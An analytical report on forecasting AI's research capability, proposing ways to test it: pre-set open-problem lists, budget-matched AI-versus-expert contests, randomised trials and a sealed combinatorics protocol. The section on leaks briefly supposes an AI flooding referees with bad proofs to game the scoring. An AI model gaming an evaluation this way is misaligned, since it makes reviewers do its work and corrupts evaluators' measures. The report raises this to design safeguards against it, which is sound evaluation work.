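Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and programming. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The panel answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025), and AI solved one of these problems about a year later. If the experts assumed a constant annual chance, their forecast implied about a 6% chance of this happening in the first year.

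Late in 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best model to score 33% on a set of 15 very hard programming problems, which meant solving five, by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability. Before that survey closed, METR estimated Anthropic's Mythos Preview at three hours and six minutes.

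AI researchers made the same kind of mistake. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, researchers in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their estimate of when machines will be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier.

The AI Futures Project made smaller errors in the opposite direction, at least until recently. In its August update, it judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, but by November it thought the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

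This record is a good reason to expect AI's skill at mathematics and coding to improve sooner than the slower forecasts predict. It is weaker evidence about the aggregate threshold, which also depends on laboratories, permits and construction. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo's technical predictions in an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, mostly came true, while his political and cultural ones mostly did not. Methods that work well for extrapolating trends in AI ability may not work for predicting when a regulator will change its rules.

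### Why the dates differ so much

The choice of trend can matter as much as the wording of the question. According to a review quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra's earlier forecasting model was nearly right about spending and hardware but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when they actually improved by about 200% a year. Over five years, efficiency would grow less than fourfold at 30% a year, but 243-fold at 200%. Cotra had based the 30% estimate mainly on one paper about progress on an image-recognition task.

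A panel with different members could also give a quite different median date. In the LEAP survey that included the Millennium Prize question, 63 of the 277 experts were computer scientists and 97 worked at policy think tanks. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Computer scientists wouldn't necessarily be better judges of the aggregate threshold, because they may know little about how long a drug trial or a chip factory takes.

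People also disagree because some of the evidence, such as the redacted parts of METR's assessment, is secret, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. Tadepalli cites a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI rather than return to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. He calculates from this that AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast, far below the sevenfold gain he had earlier used to explain Anthropic's acceleration. But GPT-5.2 was already helping researchers, and the survey doesn't measure that gain. OpenAI's staff may also use AI differently from Anthropic's.

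Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive, which would explain part of the speed-up. The company's records could settle this, but outsiders cannot see them.

### From a milestone to the threshold

| Forecast | Event | Date or chance | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | probably 2027 | every field except AI research |
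| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | number of copies doing research, physical work |
| Anthropic | "powerful AI" | by early 2027 | share of copies doing research, speed of experiments |
| METR pilot | AI progress three times as fast | 8–20% before 2029 | whether other fields speed up |
| LEAP | AGI on sale, as judged by the panel | 2050, if before 2100 | number of copies, top-level expertise, physical work |
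| AI researchers, 2023 | machines can do every task | 50% by 2047 | how many machines people build and use |

A forecaster has to add a delay to turn one of these into a date for the aggregate threshold. Suppose someone puts the chance of TED-AI at 50% by the end of 2027, 70% by the end of 2029, 80% by the end of 2032 and 85% by the end of 2034. The first number is the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, and the others are illustrative. The delay might be one year if a discovery counts as soon as AI makes it and companies have plenty of chips, three years if laboratories have to confirm it, and eight years if drugs have to pass trials and new factories have to run.

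| Delay after TED-AI | Threshold by the end of 2030 | Threshold by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 70% | 85% |
| 3 years | 50% | 80% |
| 8 years | 0% | 50% |

If the three delays are equally likely, the chance is 40% by 2030 and about 72% by 2035. The 2030 figure depends more on the choice of delay than on whether TED-AI is 35% or 65% likely before 2028. The delay matters much less to someone who accepts LEAP's dates, because moving the date from 2057 to 2065 makes little difference to a forecast that already spans several decades.

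The delay could also be negative, since AI might pass the aggregate threshold through sheer numbers before it matches the best experts at everything. A forecaster who thinks TED-AI is decades away could therefore still expect AI to pass the aggregate threshold much sooner.

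## Tests that could show the threshold had been crossed

Forecasters who expect AI to pass the aggregate threshold at very different dates could still agree in advance on what would show that it had. Nobody can have AI and humanity each do a year of the world's research separately, so a practical test has to use a sample of research or compare the world's actual output with an estimate of what people would have produced without AI.

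| Test | Comparison | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open problems fixed in advance | AI alone, if people have a score on the same list | a way to check answers, and a record of human progress |
| AI and experts with the same problem and budget | AI alone | paid experts, and full costs for both sides |
| Research groups randomly given or denied AI | with and without AI | many groups willing to work without AI |
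| Present pace against the pre-AI trend | with and without AI | long, regular records from before AI |
| Productivity growth | with and without AI | many years of economic statistics |
| A Nobel-level discovery by AI | AI alone, for one discovery | an honest account of what the AI did |

### Open problems fixed in advance

AI companies tend to announce successes but not failures. The mathematician Terence Tao has pointed out that outsiders often don't know how many problems an AI failed to solve, what the attempts cost, how much people helped, or how much of the answer was already in the literature. Choosing a list of open problems before the test, giving each the same budget, and allowing no human help removes most of these doubts.

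*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 conjectures. Bloom, who keeps the main website of Erdős problems, chose conjectures that seemed especially hard and interesting. Each model had one attempt at each, with $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove it in Lean. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra raised its total to five but increased the cost from about $20,000 to over $220,000.

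A score of two out of 68 can't be compared with humanity's performance without a human score on the same list. Past human work can't provide one, because the list excludes every problem that people had already solved. A fairer baseline is the number of problems that people solve without AI after the list is final. That number may not be zero, since other researchers solved two of the problems in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) while the paper was being prepared.

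The choice of problem list also has a large effect on the results. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI reported results on about 9% of the problems it tried for its October release, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. Lists of problems whose answers a program can check are convenient, but most open questions ask for a general proof, which such a program can't assess. Some problems on these lists may also have no answer of the required kind. Adamczewski and Bloom report that this could be true of 10–40% of the problems on Epoch AI's own list.

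The First Proof project avoids impossible questions by using ones that mathematicians have already answered but not published. In its June 2026 round, the best model got six or seven out of ten right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). But these questions had short proofs, and *First Proof* (2026) deliberately tests only the ability to answer questions, not to choose them or invent new theories.

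### AI and experts with the same budget

A direct contest gives AI and a team of experts the same problem and the same budget, but the winner may depend on the size of the budget. In *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a July 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham plots the score reached at each level of spending, with one curve for AI and another for people. He thinks that on most tasks today, AI's curve flattens sooner, so AI wins when budgets are small and people win when they are large.

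The "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget at which AI still does at least as well as people. Suppose people make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 they spend, while an agent makes it 2% faster for $1,000 and then makes no further progress. With a budget of $1,000, the agent achieves five times as much as people do. The two are equal at $5,000, which is the agent's expenditure horizon, and at $50,000 people achieve ten times as much as the agent.

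The human cost in this example is METR's rough estimate for the nanoGPT speedrun. In *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026) gave agents more than $10,000 to improve the record program and found horizons of $0 to $3,000. When METR retested the programs, the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be chance, but those from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were real. At the world's average R&D spending per researcher, $3,000 pays for two and a half days of one researcher's work. Today's models may do much better, but a contest would need far larger budgets to resemble a research project.

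Once AI outperforms people at every budget, the curves no longer cross and the horizon is undefined. Cunningham notes that one can still compare how much AI and people each spend to reach the same score. If AI could do every kind of project for $10,000 that cost people $1 million, $38 billion of AI research would match the output of the world's $3.8 trillion R&D budget. This measure also fails if people can't reach AI's score at any price. Even if AI research were that much cheaper, it might produce less in total than human R&D, because companies might spend only $1 billion on it.

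Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, gives a rule for combining many contests. The tasks fall into families, and AI and a panel of experts attempt them under the same constraints. For each family,

margin = (AI's average score − experts' average score) / standard error of the difference

Chojecki's definition of superintelligence has six conditions. One is that coverage, the share of families that AI wins, must be at least 95%. AI wins a family if its margin is at least 2, a lead that would be unlikely to arise by chance. His formal version is stricter and requires AI to win every family.

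The margin measures how certain a lead is, not how large. If tasks are scored from 0 to 1 and the gap between AI and the experts has a standard deviation of 0.1 from task to task, an average lead of 0.01 is enough to win a family of 400 tasks. The rule also ignores total output. An AI gets the same result whether companies can run ten copies of it or ten million, and it competes against a panel, not a whole profession. An AI that produced 200 times as much as humanity in nine families out of ten would still fail if it lost the tenth. Chojecki separately scores the number of tasks completed per dollar, but that doesn't measure total output either.

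### Giving some research groups AI

An experimenter could randomly assign research groups to work with or without AI, then compare what they discover. METR thinks such an experiment would be very informative but difficult to organise.

Research groups differ so much in output that the effect of AI can be hard to detect. Suppose a group one standard deviation above the typical one produces 2.7 times as much. The trial would then need about 33 groups with AI and 33 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI doubles output. It would need more than 470 of each to have the same chance of detecting a 20% gain.

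A trial could also give a wrong estimate of AI's effect on science as a whole. Groups without AI would still read papers written with it, which would make the effect look too small. If the groups with AI won more grants and journal space at the others' expense, the effect would look too large. Assigning AI to whole fields would reduce both problems, but there are few fields, and they differ even more than research groups do.

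The same trial could cover the other comparisons. If AI ran some of the laboratories with technicians but no researchers, those laboratories' results would show what AI achieves alone. For the removal comparison, the trial could take AI away from groups that already depended on it and, separately, take away the researchers.

### Trends and productivity

Comparing today's pace with the trend before AI needs no volunteers and covers everyone's work. METR did this for public records of discoveries. Analysts should choose the records and the expected date of the change before they look at the data, so that they can't pick whichever series happened to rise. They also need records of frequent events, because counts of rare ones can jump by chance. Before AI, problems on Ben Green's list were solved at a rate of just under two a year. At that rate, four or more would be solved in a single year about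 once every eight years by chance.

For engineering, METR also looked at a database of historical unit costs for 66 technologies. The data end in 2013, so they give a baseline from before modern AI. Extending them to the present could show whether products were getting cheaper faster than before. But costs also fall when factories get bigger or materials get cheaper, so the analyst would have to separate these effects from the effect of better designs.

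Productivity growth is the broadest measure. Economists calculate it as the growth in output that doesn't come from extra workers or equipment, so it includes improvements that companies never publish. But it is slow and noisy. Suppose productivity normally grows by 1% a year, with random swings that are typically 1.5 percentage points. If growth doubled to 2%, the increase would take about nine years of data to reach twice its standard error. Productivity could also rise because AI was doing accounts and answering customers, even if it had discovered nothing.

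### One great discovery

The biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed a test that is much easier for the public to understand. His *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021) calls for AI that does research largely by itself and wins a Nobel Prize by 2050. The AI would have to choose its own topics and explain why its discoveries mattered. Kitano would consider the challenge practically met once the prize committee had to worry about confusing AI with human candidates. In his slides for the National Academies, he described a stricter version of the test, in which the committee gives AI the prize without noticing that it isn't human. Ross King, one of the challenge's organisers, told Scientific American that AI might succeed well before 2050.

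Kitano calls the Nobel Prize a symbol and says a single discovery isn't enough, because he wants a continuous flow. He also says the challenge doesn't imply that AI will make all major discoveries. An AI could win a Nobel Prize and still contribute a tiny share of the year's science. It could also contribute a large share without winning one, since there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics and committees often wait decades to reward a discovery. Judges could test the aggregate threshold more directly by listing the 100 most important discoveries of each year and estimating how many AI would have made by itself.

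### A protocol for combinatorics

Combinatorics is a good field for a full trial because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check many of the results. If the field has 4,000 active researchers, paying 40 of them, or 1%, to work for a year without AI would cost $6 million at $150,000 each. The organisers should pick them at random from researchers who have published recently and pay enough that most accept, since mathematicians who volunteer to give up AI may not be typical.

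A committee collects questions that papers have described as open and draws 300 at random, which represents the field better than choosing the most famous ones. The committee decides how many points each is worth, then seals the list until the trial starts. An outside body could hold the list, such as the group at the Institute for Advanced Study that advised OpenAI on its October release. Both sides also earn points for new questions and definitions, because finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

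A formal proof in Lean counts as correct once someone confirms that it proves the intended statement. Both sides may also submit ordinary proofs, since a correct argument can be hard to put into Lean. Referees judge these proofs and the new questions without knowing which side wrote them. In First Proof's June round, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. At that workload, 150 submissions would need about 115 referees. Editors should put every submission into the same format, or the referees may recognise AI by its style.

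**Budget.** AI attempts the whole list at three levels of spending, starting fresh each time. Both sides have a year and know their budget and the scoring rules beforehand. AI's costs include computing for failed attempts. The highest level matches the $6 million that the people cost, but the aggregate threshold depends on what companies would spend. If they put $60 million a year into combinatorics, a fair comparison with 1% of the field's researchers would give AI 1% of that sum, or $600,000.

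To pass, AI must lead people by at least two standard errors, and do so again the next year on new problems. If each problem is worth one point and people solve 20, AI needs to solve 35. The lead must also hold when any one topic is removed. Seven of Bloom's problems, for example, are about Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, and one new idea could conceivably settle them all. The table shows how the trial might turn out, excluding points for new questions.

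| AI's budget in the trial | Equivalent spending on the whole field | People's score | AI's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6 million a year | 20 | 6 | people clearly ahead |
| $600,000 | $60 million a year | 20 | 24 | too close to call |
| $6 million | $600 million a year | 20 | 40 | AI clearly ahead |

With these scores, AI would be better value than people when both cost $6 million. It would clearly outproduce the whole field only if companies spent roughly $600 million a year on combinatorics.

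**Joint work.** Another 40 researchers, chosen the same way, attempt the list with AI. If they score 40, AI has doubled what people achieve, and no judge has to decide whether each idea came from a person or the AI.

Outside a trial, the decision to credit people or AI can be almost arbitrary. According to its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI credited people in August 2026 with solving a problem about the symmetries of equations, although one of them had said it would be practically impossible to separate their reasoning from the AI's. The next day it provisionally credited AI with a solution reported by three people and Claude. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases and suggested counting them as AI's if an analysis allows only two categories. This policy change could move some joint results from the human total to AI's. Anyone who counts discoveries should report joint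 work separately and calculate the result twice, once with joint work credited to people and once with it credited to AI.

### Leaks, secrets and hindsight

Even in a trial this careful, a company might have already solved some of the problems and trained its model on the answers. It would help to freeze the model before the committee draws the list, and to leave out any problem whose solution was published before the freeze. Another check is to compare the model's scores on problems the company has seen and problems it hasn't. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 50% of the 20 it did not. This result doesn't suggest cheating, although the two sets may differ in difficulty.

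People can help an AI without giving it any mathematical ideas, by choosing problems that suit it or throwing away its wrong answers. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results, so outsiders can't tell how much of this help the others received. In a trial, the AI should run without human intervention, and both sides should lose points for wrong proofs. Without that penalty, an AI could submit a hundred bad proofs with every good one and leave the referees to do part of the research.

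A company may keep its best model out of the trial, or keep that model's discoveries secret. A poor result would then show only that the tested models were below the threshold. An audit like METR's at Anthropic could check for stronger models.

Companies have a reason to train for a test that matters to investors. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's early data had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, and that their topics were public. A company could raise its models' measured time horizon by training them on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to. Using new problems each year makes this harder, but a company could still train its models on the field being tested and neglect the rest of science.

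The organisers can also change the standard after AI has met it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a conjecture that two mathematicians published in 2019 but couldn't prove. One of them had rated it moderately interesting and expected a solution to be publishable. Epoch AI later dropped a hypergraph problem, apparently the same one, because it decided the problem wasn't notable enough. That may have been the right decision, but if judges lower the value of problems after AI solves them, AI can never pass. The committee should therefore keep the points it first assigned to each problem, even if the problem turns out to be easier than it looked.

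A discovery's future importance is the hardest thing to judge. Experts may need years to tell whether a proof contains a new idea or a clever arrangement of old ones. The organisers could rescore the results after ten years, but by then the AI they tested would be long out of date. They could test the referees' judgement sooner by asking them to rate papers from 2016 that they hadn't read, then checking whether the ratings predicted which papers other mathematicians went on to use. If they didn't, the referees' ratings of the trial's results would deserve little weight.
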